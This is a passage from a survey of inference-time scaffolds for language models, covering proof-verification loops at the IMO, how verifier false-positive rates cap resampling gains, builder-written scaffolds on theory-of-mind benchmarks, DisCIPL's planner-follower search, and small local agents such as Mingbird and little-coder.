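Huang and Yang conclude that the models already had the mathematical ability and needed the loop to turn it into rigorous proofs. That is plausible, but the loop also gives a model more tokens for reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens per call and almost always used them all on its first draft. The improvement step and each correction allowed it up to 32,768 more. Giving the 32-attempt baseline the same total number of tokens would be a fairer test. MathArena confirmed the benefit on another contest, the 2025 International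 Mathematics Competition for university students, where the loop raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 57.7% to 94.5%.

The loop can also work with a small model that has the right training. In *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*, Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026) trained SU-01, a model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, to write, check and repair proofs. On the IMO 2025 problems, it cleared the bronze threshold without a loop and scored 35 points, exactly the gold threshold, with a loop modelled on Huang and Yang's.

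SU-01 thus did about as well as the three frontier models in a similar loop, which is closer to a direct comparison of all four than most of these results are. However, SU-01 is from 2026 and the others are from 2025. Six problems are also too few to separate strong systems, especially when all of them solve about five.

### NVIDIA's open recipe: training or the loop?

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes an IMO system that combines training, sampling and repair, and reports enough results to compare their effects. The system uses three versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open-weight model with 550 billion parameters, so it is evidence about large models only. One version is the general release, another was trained on proofs and critiques written by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the third was trained by reinforcement learning that rewarded good proofs.

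The three versions together write 384 proofs per problem. The two specially trained versions then each judge every proof eight times, and the system accepts a proof only if all 16 judgements give full marks. If no proof passes, the models use the critiques to revise the 16 best, producing 192 new proofs. This can repeat for up to eight rounds. A further 48 judgements per finalist determine which proof to submit.

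At IMO 2026, the system scored 30 of 42 points, one above the gold threshold. It solved Problems 1, 4 and 5 in the first round and Problem 2 in the second, and earned one point on each of the other two.

The evidence on training comes from a development set of 30 problems worth 210 points in total, with proofs graded by a jury of three proprietary models. The table shows the score of the best-ranked proof for each problem, whether or not the system had accepted it.

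| Version | After the first round | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| General release | – | 162 |
| Trained on written proofs | 127 | 165 |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 135 | 180 |
| All three together | 158 | 188 |

With the full loop, reinforcement learning added 18 points, from 162 to 180, while training on written proofs added 3. Repeated revision added about 45 points to the version trained by reinforcement learning. So revision contributed more than twice as much as training, and the general release with revision beat both trained versions without it. These are estimates, because the first-round scores for single versions come from a different run with more varied prompts. They also leave out the benefit of sampling 128 proofs in the first round, since there is no score for a single attempt.

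Moshkov and colleagues also report scores that count only accepted proofs. On that measure, the general release rises from 34 points after one round to 145 after eight. This exaggerates the loop's benefit because a good proof that one judge marked down counts as zero, so part of the rise comes from getting proofs accepted rather than from solving more problems.

Training mattered far more for Nomos 1. One likely reason is that the general release of Nemotron 3 Ultra was already good at proofs, whereas the small Qwen model was not. A loop can only improve proofs that the model has some chance of repairing.

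Mixing models also helped more than sampling one model again. Attempts from one model tend to fail on the same problems. Doubling the first-round attempts from the version trained by reinforcement learning raised its score from 135 to 139. Adding 64 attempts from the version trained on written proofs instead, which used about the same number of tokens, raised the score from 135 to 159.

### When the verifier accepts wrong answers

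All these systems depend on how often they accept a wrong answer. Suppose that a model is right with probability *p*, and that a verifier accepts every right answer and a share *f* of the wrong ones. Then

chance that an accepted answer is right = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

If 5% of 1,000 sampled answers are right, 50 are right and 950 are wrong. A verifier that accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones will accept the 50 right answers and about 48 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right 51% of the time. If the verifier accepts only 0.1% of wrong answers, about one gets through, and an accepted answer is right 98% of the time.

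Generating 10,000 answers instead would give ten times as many of both kinds, so the percentages would stay the same. More sampling only makes it likelier that the verifier accepts something. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the full formula for *N* attempts when the scaffold picks at random among the accepted answers. In this simplified case it becomes

chance of submitting a right answer = *p*/*s* × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*), where *s* = *p* + (1 − *p*)*f*

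With *p* and *f* both 0.05, the system chooses a correct answer 33% of the time from ten attempts and 51% from fifty. Further attempts add almost nothing, even though at least one of the fifty is correct 92% of the time (pass@50). A model that is right 60% of the time on its first attempt would beat this system no matter how many samples the system took.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write short functions until one passed the ordinary tests of the HumanEval and MBPP benchmarks, then ran much more thorough tests on the accepted functions. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its accepted functions that were wrong. For several models, even unlimited attempts would not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o.

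Extra attempts can do harm when wrong answers are heavily penalized. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a right one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that test. Models solve easy tasks early, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where *p* is small. When *p* and *f* are both 0.001, an accepted answer is right only half the time. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same pattern in mathematics, where an answer was more likely to be wrong if the problem had needed more attempts before one passed.

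Stroebl and colleagues tested models that are now old, and much of the effect they found came from tasks with poor tests. Their arithmetic still applies to current models, but how much it matters in practice depends on the verifier. Better tests reduce *f* and raise the ceiling, and with a sound proof checker *f* is practically zero.

Iyengar repeated the programming measurements with 17 models and found what looks like the opposite result. The share of wrong programs that passed the ordinary HumanEval tests rose from 1.5% for the weak Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Iyengar calls this a replication but measured *f*, whereas Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of accepted programs that were wrong, so the two results can both be true. Suppose a strong model is right 85% of the time and a weak one 10%. With those values of *f*, about 95% of the strong model's accepted programs are right,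 compared with 88% of the weak model's. The strong model does better because it writes far fewer wrong programs, although a larger share of them pass the tests.

A scaffold can exceed this ceiling if it does better than picking at random among the accepted answers. On MATH-500, choosing the answer with the highest combined score from several verifiers reached 86–93%, compared with about 81% when model judges only accepted or rejected answers. On the science test GPQA, the same method got about 43%, worse than using a single judge.

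Repeated checks can also reduce *f*, but only if their mistakes differ. If a verifier misses a flaw 20% of the time and each check is independent, Huang and Yang's five passes would let the flaw through about once in 3,000 cases. In Iyengar's data, however, at least six of eight model judges accepted a third of the wrong MATH-500 answers, and taking a majority of nine calls instead of one slightly increased the share of wrong answers accepted.

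Requiring unanimity works better, but it also rejects some correct proofs. Moshkov and colleagues tested their judges on 300 proofs. The general release, with eight unanimous judgements, accepted 32% of the wrong proofs and 77% of the right ones. The 16-judgement panel used at the IMO accepted 1.1% of the wrong proofs and 19% of the right ones. If 5% of proofs were right, an accepted proof would be right 11% of the time with the general release and 47% with the panel. Both figures would probably be higher in ordinary use, because the test set had an unusually large share of difficult, convincing proofs.

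The system can tolerate rejecting four out of five correct proofs because a rejected proof stays in the pool, where the models can revise it or submit it later, whereas accepting a wrong proof ends the search. The panel accepted 25 of the 300 proofs, and the jury gave 23 of them full marks. Of the other two, one had a minor flaw and one was worthless because a counterexample disproves its answer, yet all three versions of the model had given the worthless proof full marks in all eight of their judgements.

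## Scaffolds that a stronger model writes for a weaker one

People designed HOA, GenCluster and Nomos, which took time and knowledge of the task. A strong model could instead study some examples and write a scaffold once, and a cheaper model could then run inside it as often as needed. Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this idea at Salesforce in *AI4AI at Test-Time*. They call the strong model the builder and the cheaper one the target, and they leave the target's parameters unchanged.

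### Beliefs about beliefs

The questions test theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know, believe and want. Suppose Anna and Ben see a lemon in a blue box. Ben leaves, and Anna moves the lemon to a red box, not knowing that Ben is watching through the window. Ben now thinks the lemon is in the red box, but Anna thinks he still believes it is in the blue one. Anna has a second-order belief, which is a belief about someone else's belief.

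The 3,900 questions come from four benchmarks:

- BigToM (1,200 questions) asks what a person believes, wants or will do after something changes. The answer depends on whether the person noticed the change.
- Hi-ToM (1,200) asks about nested beliefs up to the fourth order, in stories with several rooms and some deception.
- MMToM-QA (600) describes what someone does at home and asks which goal or belief best explains it.
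- MuMA-ToM (900) involves several people and asks about their goals towards each other, and what they believe about each other's goals.

Without a scaffold, GPT-5.4-mini scored 50% on BigToM and 41% on MMToM-QA. Both benchmarks offer two options per question, so guessing would score about 50%. The MMToM-QA score is clearly below that, which suggests a problem other than weak reasoning. The grading program may have failed to parse some answers, or the model may have chosen the most likely option when a question asked for the least likely.

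### Building from 195 examples

Each builder worked in a coding environment such as Cursor or Claude Code. It started with 195 questions and their answers (5% of each benchmark), a short program that calls the target, and written instructions. It could build any kind of scaffold, including code that answers questions without the target. It could also test its work on the 195 questions, but the instructions warned that each test would count against it. Builders ran about five tests on average. A person then ran the finished scaffold on the full set.

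The table gives the average of the four benchmark scores. All the models in it are proprietary.

| Model and scaffold | Average score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, bare | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.4, bare | 61.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, mean of 57 builder-written scaffolds | 76.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, best builder-written scaffold | 91.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, UserHarness (designed by people) | 93.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, bare | 76.1% |
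| Gemini 3.5 Flash, mean of 15 builder-written scaffolds | 87.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, UserHarness | 94.1% |

GPT-5.4-mini did better with each of the 57 scaffolds than without one. Scores depended most on which model wrote the scaffold. GPT-5.5's scaffolds averaged 87.5%, while Grok 0.1's averaged 56.3%. Letting Opus 4.7 reason for longer while writing raised its scaffolds' average from 71.1% to 85.6%, but scaffold-writing models that tested more often on the 195 questions did hardly any better.

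Results also varied between runs of the same builder. Sonnet 4.6, working in Claude Code, wrote scaffolds that scored 66.9%, 82.9% and 87.0%. Qian and colleagues found that scores varied most where builders relied on code, because one wrong rule can produce wrong answers to a whole class of questions. They suggest building two or three scaffolds and keeping the one that does best on the practice questions, since practice scores predicted final scores closely.

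The builder doesn't have to be stronger than the target. GPT-5.4-mini averaged 68.1% with scaffolds it wrote for itself, which is more than GPT-5.4 scored without a scaffold. But most of that gain came from BigToM, where GPT-5.4-mini reached 98%, while it stayed at 47% on MuMA-ToM.

Nobody ran GPT-5.4 in any of these scaffolds, so it is unclear whether it would have kept its lead over GPT-5.4-mini. The table does include results for GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash with and without UserHarness, an earlier scaffold by some of the same researchers that reconstructs what each person saw, did, believed and wanted. UserHarness cut the gap between the two models from 27.3 points to 0.2. Both still missed about 6% of the questions, so the stronger model had some room to score higher, unless the answer key is wrong on those questions.

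### Code that does the reasoning

Qian and colleagues read the code of every scaffold to see which techniques it used. All 57 enforced a strict answer format, and 54 identified which benchmark a question came from and sent it to a procedure for that benchmark. Forty-five had extra logic for questions that ask for the least likely option or contain a negation. These 45 averaged 78.2%, compared with 69.3% for the other 12, although better builders may have been more likely to include such logic. The benefit of strict formatting can't be estimated this way because every scaffold used it.

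Just over half of the scaffolds contained a solver, which is ordinary code that works out the answer. For the lemon story, a solver could list every event and who saw it. To find where Anna thinks Ben thinks the lemon is, it would keep only the events that Anna saw Ben see and report the lemon's last location among them, which is the blue box. For a third-order question, it would apply the filter once more.

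For 18 of the runs, Qian and colleagues report the share of questions that code answered without calling the target model. In the best run it was 86%. In a run by Opus 4.7 that scored 87.9%, the share rounds to 100%. The target model, GPT-5.4-mini, contributed practically nothing to that score, so replacing it with a small open-weight model, or removing it, would barely change the result. This run is close to the extreme case of the loop that tries all 900 three-digit numbers.

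Runs in which code answered more questions generally scored higher, with a correlation of 0.72. This is partly because GPT-5.5 wrote most of the scaffolds near the top on both measures. The difference was much smaller among GPT-5.5's five runs on the list, with 90.3% for the run in which code answered the most questions and 87.2% for the one in which it answered the fewest.

Some benchmarks suit code better than others. On average, code answered about 94% of the questions in BigToM, 51% in Hi-ToM, 44% in MMToM-QA and 36% in MuMA-ToM. BigToM stories usually make it clear whether the person noticed the change, so a rule can derive the answer from that. All six of GPT-5.5's scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini scored 100% on BigToM.

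BigToM alone accounts for about 40% of the average gain across the 57 runs, but the best run also raised the average on the other three benchmarks from 48% to 88%.

### How much of this is elicitation?

Qian and colleagues argue that scaffolding mainly recovers ability that the target model already has but doesn't use reliably. They point out that gains were largest where the bare model had scored lowest, with a correlation of 0.75. But the same pattern would appear if the scaffold supplied all the ability. A scaffold that scored 90% with any model would add 40 points to a model that scores 50% alone and 10 points to one that scores 80%.

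Sonnet 4.6's best scaffold is better evidence for elicitation. It scored 87.0%, but code answered only 46% of the questions. Even if the code was always right, GPT-5.4-mini must have answered about 76% of the remaining questions correctly, compared with about 50% of all the questions without a scaffold. The prompts may have helped, for example by listing who was in the room at each point, but the model clearly did much of the reasoning itself.

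The labelled examples are another advantage that the bare models lacked. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 98% on MuMA-ToM without a scaffold but only 49% on BigToM, whose questions look easier. The low score more plausibly reflects some convention in BigToM's answer key or format that the bare prompt didn't convey and that builders could learn from the 195 answers. A model this good at following several people's goals can probably tell whether one person noticed a change. A fairer baseline would put a few of those answered questions in the bare model's prompt.

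Running the finished scaffolds with a much weaker open-weight model would show how much of the ability came from the code and how far the results apply to open-weight models, since neither target model was open-weight. The large open-weight model gpt-oss-120b was only a baseline without a scaffold, and GPT-5.4-mini with its best scaffold beat it on all four benchmarks. Code gives the same answers with any model, so it should carry over completely. Strict formatting and routing probably would too. The prompts are less certain to carry over, because SWIFT's workflow helped several models on MATH but lowered Gemma 3 12B's score by ten points.

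### New wording and harder questions

Scores on the full set averaged only two points below the builders' best scores on the 195 practice examples, so the scaffolds did not merely fit those examples. But both sets came from the same benchmarks, with the same style of story and question, and Qian and colleagues did not test the finished scaffolds on reworded questions.

BigToM's stories come from templates, so a scaffold's rules may depend on particular phrases. For example, code that looks for "does not notice" could fail on a story in which the person "had already gone home". If the scaffold detects that no rule applies, it can pass the question to the model, and 34 of the 57 scaffolds had a fallback of this kind. Accuracy would then drop towards what the model can do with the scaffold's prompts. If a rule applies by mistake, the scaffold returns a wrong answer without warning.

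The paper defends using such regularities by arguing that finding them is part of a builder's skill. That's reasonable if the aim is to measure builders, and a company whose questions all come from the same form may be happy with a scaffold that works only for that form. But success that depends on these regularities is much weaker evidence that GPT-5.4-mini has become good at theory of mind. An easy check would be to have another model paraphrase the stories without changing the answers, then run the same scaffolds again.

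Some questions stayed hard even without rewording. Across the eight strongest scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, accuracy on Hi-ToM fell from 99.9% on questions about where an object really is to 81.4% on first-order beliefs and 70.0% on fourth-order beliefs. Deception lowered accuracy further. A solver with the right rules should do equally well at every depth, because it only has to repeat the same filter. So either the builders' rules were incomplete or the scaffolds left many of the deeper questions to the model.

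Goal inference was the other weak point. If someone opens a fridge and closes it without taking anything, code can easily record the actions, but it also has to judge which of several goals makes them most likely. On the hardest type of MMToM-QA question, the eight scaffolds averaged 68%. With UserHarness, GPT-5.4-mini scored 98% on MMToM-QA as a whole, so this weakness isn't a fixed limit of the model.

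### When the target is already good

Five builders wrote scaffolds for both GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash. On average, the scaffolds raised GPT-5.4-mini's score from 48.8% to 75.0%, but Gemini's only from 76.1% to 87.1%. Nearly all of Gemini's gain came from BigToM. Gains on coding benchmarks can similarly shrink as models improve.

| Benchmark | Gemini 3.5 Flash, bare | With builder-written scaffolds |
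|---|---|---|
| BigToM | 49% | 92% |
| Hi-ToM | 82% | 77% |
| MMToM-QA | 75% | 84% |
| MuMA-ToM | 98% | 96% |

The losses on Hi-ToM and MuMA-ToM are consistent with imperfect code replacing a good model. A solver that is right 80% of the time helps a model that gets 57% of Hi-ToM right on its own, but hurts one that gets 82%. Builders adjusted somewhat, leaving Hi-ToM entirely to the model in 40% of scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini and 60% for Gemini.

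However, the practice set contained only about 60 Hi-ToM questions, so a loss of four or five points meant two or three more wrong answers, which is well within the noise. A builder needs more examples to avoid lowering a strong target's score than to raise a weak one's.

### DisCIPL: a search program for each request

Code can also direct a small model as it writes. *Self-Steering Language Models* (Grand, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes DisCIPL, an MIT system in which a large "planner" model writes a search program and small "follower" models carry it out. In the main experiments, the planner was GPT-4o, a proprietary model, and the follower was Llama 3.2 1B, an open-weight model with about a billion parameters.

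The tasks have rules that code can check. One asks for a sentence of exactly 18 words in which the fourth is "Glasgow", the eighth is "in" and the eleventh is "and". GPT-4o writes a Python program with one function that extends the text and another that checks the finished result. The scaffold then runs, say, 16 copies of the program in parallel.

1. In each copy, Llama writes three words and the program adds "Glasgow".
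2. The scaffold weights each partial sentence by how probable Llama finds it under a separate prompt, which asks only for a sentence that is grammatical and makes sense. "The students at Glasgow" gets a higher weight than "The big brown Glasgow".
3. If a few copies hold most of the weight, the scaffold draws a new set of 16 in proportion to the weights. Good beginnings multiply and bad ones disappear.
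4. The copies continue to the next required word, and finally to the eighteenth word.

This method is called sequential Monte Carlo. To decide when to redraw, the scaffold scales the weights *w* so that they add up to 1 and calculates

effective number of copies = 1 / (*w*₁² + *w*₂² + … + *w*ₙ²)

The number is 16 when sixteen copies have equal weight and 1 when a single copy has all the weight. The scaffold redraws the copies when the number falls below a set threshold.

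The program counts the words and inserts the required ones, so Llama only has to make the sentence read like English. To do this, the program needs the probabilities of possible next tokens and a way to forbid some of them. Anyone running downloaded weights has both, but proprietary services usually restrict them.

The table shows the percentage of outputs that obeyed all the rules, according to the April 2025 version of the paper. The puzzles were an eight-line poem with eight words per line, a grant abstract that avoids 17 obvious words, a shopping list within a budget, and a travel itinerary.

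| System | Sentences | Paragraphs | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B alone | 4 | 60 | 8 |
| Llama, with only the final check | 11 | 79 | 25 |
| Llama in DisCIPL | 81 | 88 | 42 |
| Llama in DisCIPL, planner shown an expert's program | 94 | 89 | 70 |
| GPT-4o alone | 24 | 87 | 25 |
| o1 alone | 95 | 99 | 82 |

On sentences, Llama with the program did far better than GPT-4o alone and came fairly close to o1, OpenAI's reasoning model. Sampling with a final check added little because Llama almost never obeyed the rules by chance, so its ability to follow them came mostly from the program. However, a model judge rated the sentences Llama wrote with the program as less coherent, giving them about 5.7 out of 10, compared with 7.7 for o1's and 9.1 for GPT-4o's.

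On puzzles, the planner's programs were the main weakness. Showing GPT-4o an expert's program for the task raised the score from 42% to 70% with the same follower. Even after three attempts at fixing errors, 18% of puzzle runs still ended in an error. Other bugs produced no error message. One program, meant to produce a sentence of 102 characters, stopped Llama at exactly 102 and then forced it to add a punctuation mark.

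The planner sometimes did better when it wrote the text itself. GPT-4o alone produced a valid grant abstract 98% of the time, while Llama running GPT-4o's program did so only 20% of the time. On the shopping list, DisCIPL succeeded in 50% of attempts, compared with 40% for o1 and none for GPT-4o alone. These puzzle figures come from only ten runs per task. Grand and colleagues also tested Qwen3-1.7B, another small open-weight model, as a follower. Their table has no scores for GPT-4o or o1 running the same programs, so the four-way comparison is missing here as well.

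MIT CSAIL's *New method enables small language models to solve complex reasoning tasks* also reports that DisCIPL's reasoning was 40.1% shorter than o1's and its cost 80.2% lower. The followers cost 1,000 to 10,000 times less per token than comparable reasoning models, so most of the remaining cost probably comes from GPT-4o. GPT-4o has to write a new program for every request, which makes DisCIPL less dependent on fixed wording than the Salesforce scaffolds. But a Salesforce builder is paid for only once, and its scaffold can then answer thousands of questions.

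## Agents of 2 to 35 billion parameters on local machines

DisCIPL's one-billion-parameter followers still need GPT-4o to write their programs, but other scaffolds leave a whole job to a small model on a single graphics card. The model works as an agent, meaning that it plans, calls tools and reads the results in a loop until it decides it is done. Unless noted otherwise, the models below are small and open-weight. The agents' tasks are closer to office work than to proofs, but code can still check the results.

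### One model in three roles

AppWorld tests agents on nine simulated, connected apps. An agent carries out a request by writing Python code that calls the apps' 457 functions. It has to log in, keep the access tokens it receives, and use the exact argument names in the documentation.

In *Three Roles, One Model*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-8B on 168 of these tasks on one 24 GB graphics card. On its own, the model often called a function without reading the documentation, got an error, and guessed at other argument names. The failed calls filled its context until it lost the access token, so it logged in again and got stuck in a loop.

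The scaffold uses the same unchanged model in three roles:

- The *agent* reads the history and the latest result, then writes the next piece of code.
- The *summariser* starts work once the history passes about 6,000 tokens. It keeps the first 26 and last 6 messages and condenses the rest, but has to copy access tokens and app outputs word for word.
- The *corrector* revises the agent's code before it runs. It gets the documentation for the functions in that code, and the last result if the previous step failed. It doesn't see the conversation, which makes it less likely to continue the agent's mistakes.

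The table shows the percentage of tasks completed without the scaffold and then with it. Compressing the parameters to four bits leaves more of the graphics card's memory for a longer context.

| Difficulty | 16-bit, 12,000-token context | 4-bit, 32,000-token context |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 15.8 → 26.3 | 5.3 → 14.0 |
| Middle | 0 → 0 | 2.1 → 4.2 |
| Hardest | 0 → 0 | 1.6 → 0 |
| All tasks | 5.4 → 8.9 | 3.0 → 5.9 |

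In the 16-bit version, the total rose from 9 tasks to 15, all at the easiest level. Chance could explain part of such a small difference.

The corrector seems to have helped most. In the 4-bit version, it raised the total from 5 tasks to 8 by itself, and the summariser added 2 more. After the change, the failures that GPT-4o classified as wrong arguments fell from 29 to 15. Login failures, which the summariser was supposed to prevent, only fell from 46 to 43, and planning errors rose from 43 to 54. McClendon and colleagues think the scaffold removed mechanical errors that had been hiding the model's weak planning, which is plausible. The corrector can also do harm on long tasks, because it doesn't see the history and so sometimes makes up an access token.

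Qwen3-8B with the scaffold completed three more tasks than DeepSeek-Coder 33B Instruct, a small open-weight model four times its size, which scored 7.1%. McClendon and colleagues acknowledge that this difference isn't statistically significant. The 7.1% is also an older result, from AppWorld's original 2024 evaluation. In that evaluation, the large open-weight Llama 3 70B scored 20.8% and the proprietary GPT-4o scored 48.8%. None of the three models evaluated in 2024 had the three-role scaffold.

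The basic setup may matter more than the roles. McClendon and colleagues cite another team's score of 15.0% for Qwen3-8B without a memory system, averaged over four attempts per task, and attribute the difference from their own 5.4% to the repeated attempts. But averaging over attempts doesn't raise the expected score, although counting a task as solved if any of the four attempts succeeds would. Some other difference in setup, perhaps the context length or the sampling settings, probably affected the score more than the scaffold did.

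### Checking whether the work is finished

A corrector can't help once the agent has stopped, and very small models often stop before producing anything. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) presents a scaffold designed around this problem and compares it with the existing scaffolds goose, opencode and agent-mini.

Four models each attempted 18 tasks in each scaffold, for a total of 288 runs. Every run had a context window of about 32,000 tokens and used no reasoning mode. The time limit was 90 minutes, or 180 for the three longest tasks. In one task, the model receives a messy file of sensor readings and must produce a profile of the data, a cleaning script, the cleaned data, a summary for each sensor and a written validation. A program scores the files left in the working folder and gives partial credit.

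| Scaffold | Gemma 4 E2B (2B) | Qwen3.5 4B | Gemma 4 12B | Ornith 1.5 35B (3B active) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mingbird | 82.1 | 87.6 | 90.6 | 94.1 |
| goose | 27.1 | 80.1 | 77.2 | 67.9 |
| opencode | 1.7 | 46.5 | 53.9 | 89.6 |
| agent-mini | 24.7 | 70.6 | 57.6 | 9.2 |

The scores are percentages of the available credit. The 2B model in Mingbird beat the 35B model in goose, but the 35B model in Mingbird beat both. Moving both models from goose to Mingbird reduced the gap between them from 41 points to 12. The comparison covers all four combinations of model and system, but both models are small, and the stronger one had little room left to improve.

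With the 2B model, the three other scaffolds scored zero in 31 of 54 runs, and 53 of the 54 ended within two minutes. Mingbird deals with early stopping by running checks when the model reports that it has finished. It looks for missing files and unfinished steps in the plan, and runs the task's tests if there are any. If a check fails, it rejects the report and gives the model instructions for what to do next. Mingbird rejected a report in 40 of its 72 runs, and 36 of those still earned at least half the credit.

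Mingbird also detects repetition by comparing each tool call and its arguments with the previous ones. It first warns the model and later disables the tool. Before this rule existed, one run made 156 identical calls and produced no files.

Wang and Huang tested the completion checks separately on 18 new tasks, with three runs each. The 2B model scored 86.1 with all the checks and 71.0 when Mingbird only showed it the task again before letting it finish. Telling the model to verify its files didn't have the same effect as having a program run the checks. When Wang and Huang added that instruction to all four scaffolds, Mingbird's lead didn't detectably change.

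The comparison with other scaffolds is less certain. The model never called a tool in 21 of opencode's 72 runs, and agent-mini failed almost immediately in most of its 35B runs. Part of the gap therefore comes from software that didn't work with these models. Even with full marks for those 21 runs, opencode would score 76.2 overall, compared with Mingbird's 88.6.

Wang and Huang also wrote the tasks and the scoring program. In the sensor task, the program checks only that each file exists or that the script compiles, although other tasks have stricter checks. On τ²-bench, an independent test in which agents serve simulated customers, Qwen3.5 4B completed 85.6% of tasks in Mingbird and 79.1% with the benchmark's own simple agent. Without the telecom tasks, nearly all of which the model solved either way, the figures are 75.6% and 69.5%, a difference that chance could explain. The large advantage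 at 2B therefore hasn't been independently confirmed yet.

Adding more features didn't keep improving the results. On nine of the original tasks, the 2B model's score fell from 91.4 in the version used for the main comparison to 78.8 in a later version with more features.

### A coding agent adapted to a 9B model

Coding agents can require a similar amount of self-management. In *Honey, I Shrunk the Coding Agent*, the developer itayinbarr tested Qwen3.5-9B on the 225 exercises of the Aider Polyglot benchmark, which covers six programming languages. The model solved 19.1% of them in Aider, an existing coding tool, and 45.6% in little-coder, a scaffold adapted to small models. The little-coder figure is the average of two runs with nearly the same result.

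To protect working code, one change stops the tool for writing new files from overwriting existing ones and directs the model to edit them instead. The tool blocked an overwrite on 57% of exercises. Another change limits reasoning to 2,048 tokens. When the model reaches the limit, which happened about 0.9 times per exercise, the scaffold keeps the partial reasoning and makes the model continue with thinking mode off. The scaffold also repairs malformed tool calls and adds short notes on tools and algorithms when they seem relevant.

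These counts show that the changes were active, but not how much each one helped, as itayinbarr acknowledges. The comparison with Aider also doesn't isolate the effect of adapting the scaffold to small models. Both scaffolds allowed two attempts per exercise, with test results shown before the second, but Aider makes one model call per attempt while little-coder can take up to 20 turns. The notes on algorithms may also supply knowledge that the model lacked. The same multi-turn agent without the changes would be a better baseline.

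Qwen3.5-9B in little-coder also scored higher than some much larger models on Aider's public leaderboard, including the proprietary GPT-4.5 preview and the open-weight gpt-oss-120b. Those models ran in Aider, so the comparison does not show how they would score in little-coder.

### What a workspace adds at each size

*Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) varies the model and keeps the scaffold simple. Its 15 tasks use public-transport and city data. One task is to clean a timetable by removing duplicate stops and invalid coordinates, while keeping the time 25:10:00, which is valid for a service that runs past midnight.

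Each model tried every task five times under three conditions. In the first two, shown in the first two columns of the table, it had to return all its files in one reply, given either the task description alone or the description and a summary of the input files. In the third, the workspace, it could read files, run commands, look at the results and make corrections before submitting. Automatic checks then decided whether the files were right, with no partial credit. The small models ran with 4-bit parameters on one 24 GB graphics card.

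| Model | One reply | With file summary | Workspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 4.0% | 8.0% | 10.7% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 12.0% | 21.3% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 28.0% | 32.0% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 62.7% | 77.3% | 98.7% |
| Qwen3.5 35B (3B active) | 42.7% | 61.3% | 93.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0% | 5.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 52.0% | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (552B, large) | 100% | 93.3% | 100% |

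The 2B model passed 8 of its 75 workspace attempts, while the 4B model passed 58. The 4B model gained far more from the workspace than from knowing what the files looked like. It also used far more computation in the workspace, where a typical attempt across the Qwen models used about 110,000 tokens, roughly fifty times as many as a single reply.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which García-Carrasco and colleagues ran once per task through a hosted service, solved every task with or without the workspace. With the workspace, its lead shrank from 37 points to 1 over the 27B model and from 88 points to 23 over the 4B model. As in several earlier comparisons, though, the stronger model had no room to improve.

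The workspace also changed how the models failed. Across eight 4-bit Qwen models, crashed scripts caused 158 of the 338 failures in the plain one-reply condition but only 2 of the 115 in the workspace. A model that sees an error message can usually fix the crash. The workspace brought new kinds of failure, but only in the 2B model, where 18 attempts ended in malformed tool calls and 13 in repetitive loops.

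For models of 4B and up, most of the remaining failures came from mistakes in doing the task, such as a wrong filter or total. These caused 13 of the 4B model's 17 failures and 9 of the 9B model's 15. Badly formatted files, such as one with an unquoted label containing a comma, were about as common as before. A final check that reopens each file, like Mingbird's, might catch them.

A model with a high average score can also be unreliable. The 9B model got all five attempts right on only 60% of the tasks, compared with 93% for the 27B model. But the 9B model needs only about 6.5 GB for its parameters, so it can run on a modest machine without sending data elsewhere. Compressing the 2B, 4B and 9B models from 16-bit to 4-bit didn't change their scores by more than the test's uncertainty.

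### Small teams against one larger model

Several copies of a small model might divide up a task that one can't handle alone. Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, tested teams in which an orchestrator model plans the work and delegates it to three helpers: one for web search, one for running code and one for reading files. The helpers don't talk to each other, and a shared record of results replaces the full conversation.

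Qwen3-32B, the larger model in this comparison, is still small by the definition used here. The team consists of copies of Qwen3-8B. The table shows accuracy when the single model or the orchestrator has reasoning mode on.

| Setup | GAIA | GPQA | AIME | MuSiQue | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, no tools | 8.5 | 50.0 | 36.7 | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| 8B, using tools itself | 21.8 | 45.5 | 40.0 | 13.0 | 3.0 |
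| 8B team | 23.0 | 58.6 | 55.0 | 14.0 | 4.0 |
| 32B, no tools | 11.5 | 61.1 | 45.0 | 9.0 | 2.5 |
| 32B, using tools itself | 23.0 | 60.1 | 45.0 | 15.0 | 6.5 |

MuSiQue requires combining facts from several sources, and Humanity's Last Exam has very hard expert questions. The 8B team clearly beat the single 32B model only on AIME. It tied on GAIA and was behind on the other three benchmarks. The conference abstract of *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* therefore overstates the results when it claims that small teams "consistently outperform" much larger models.

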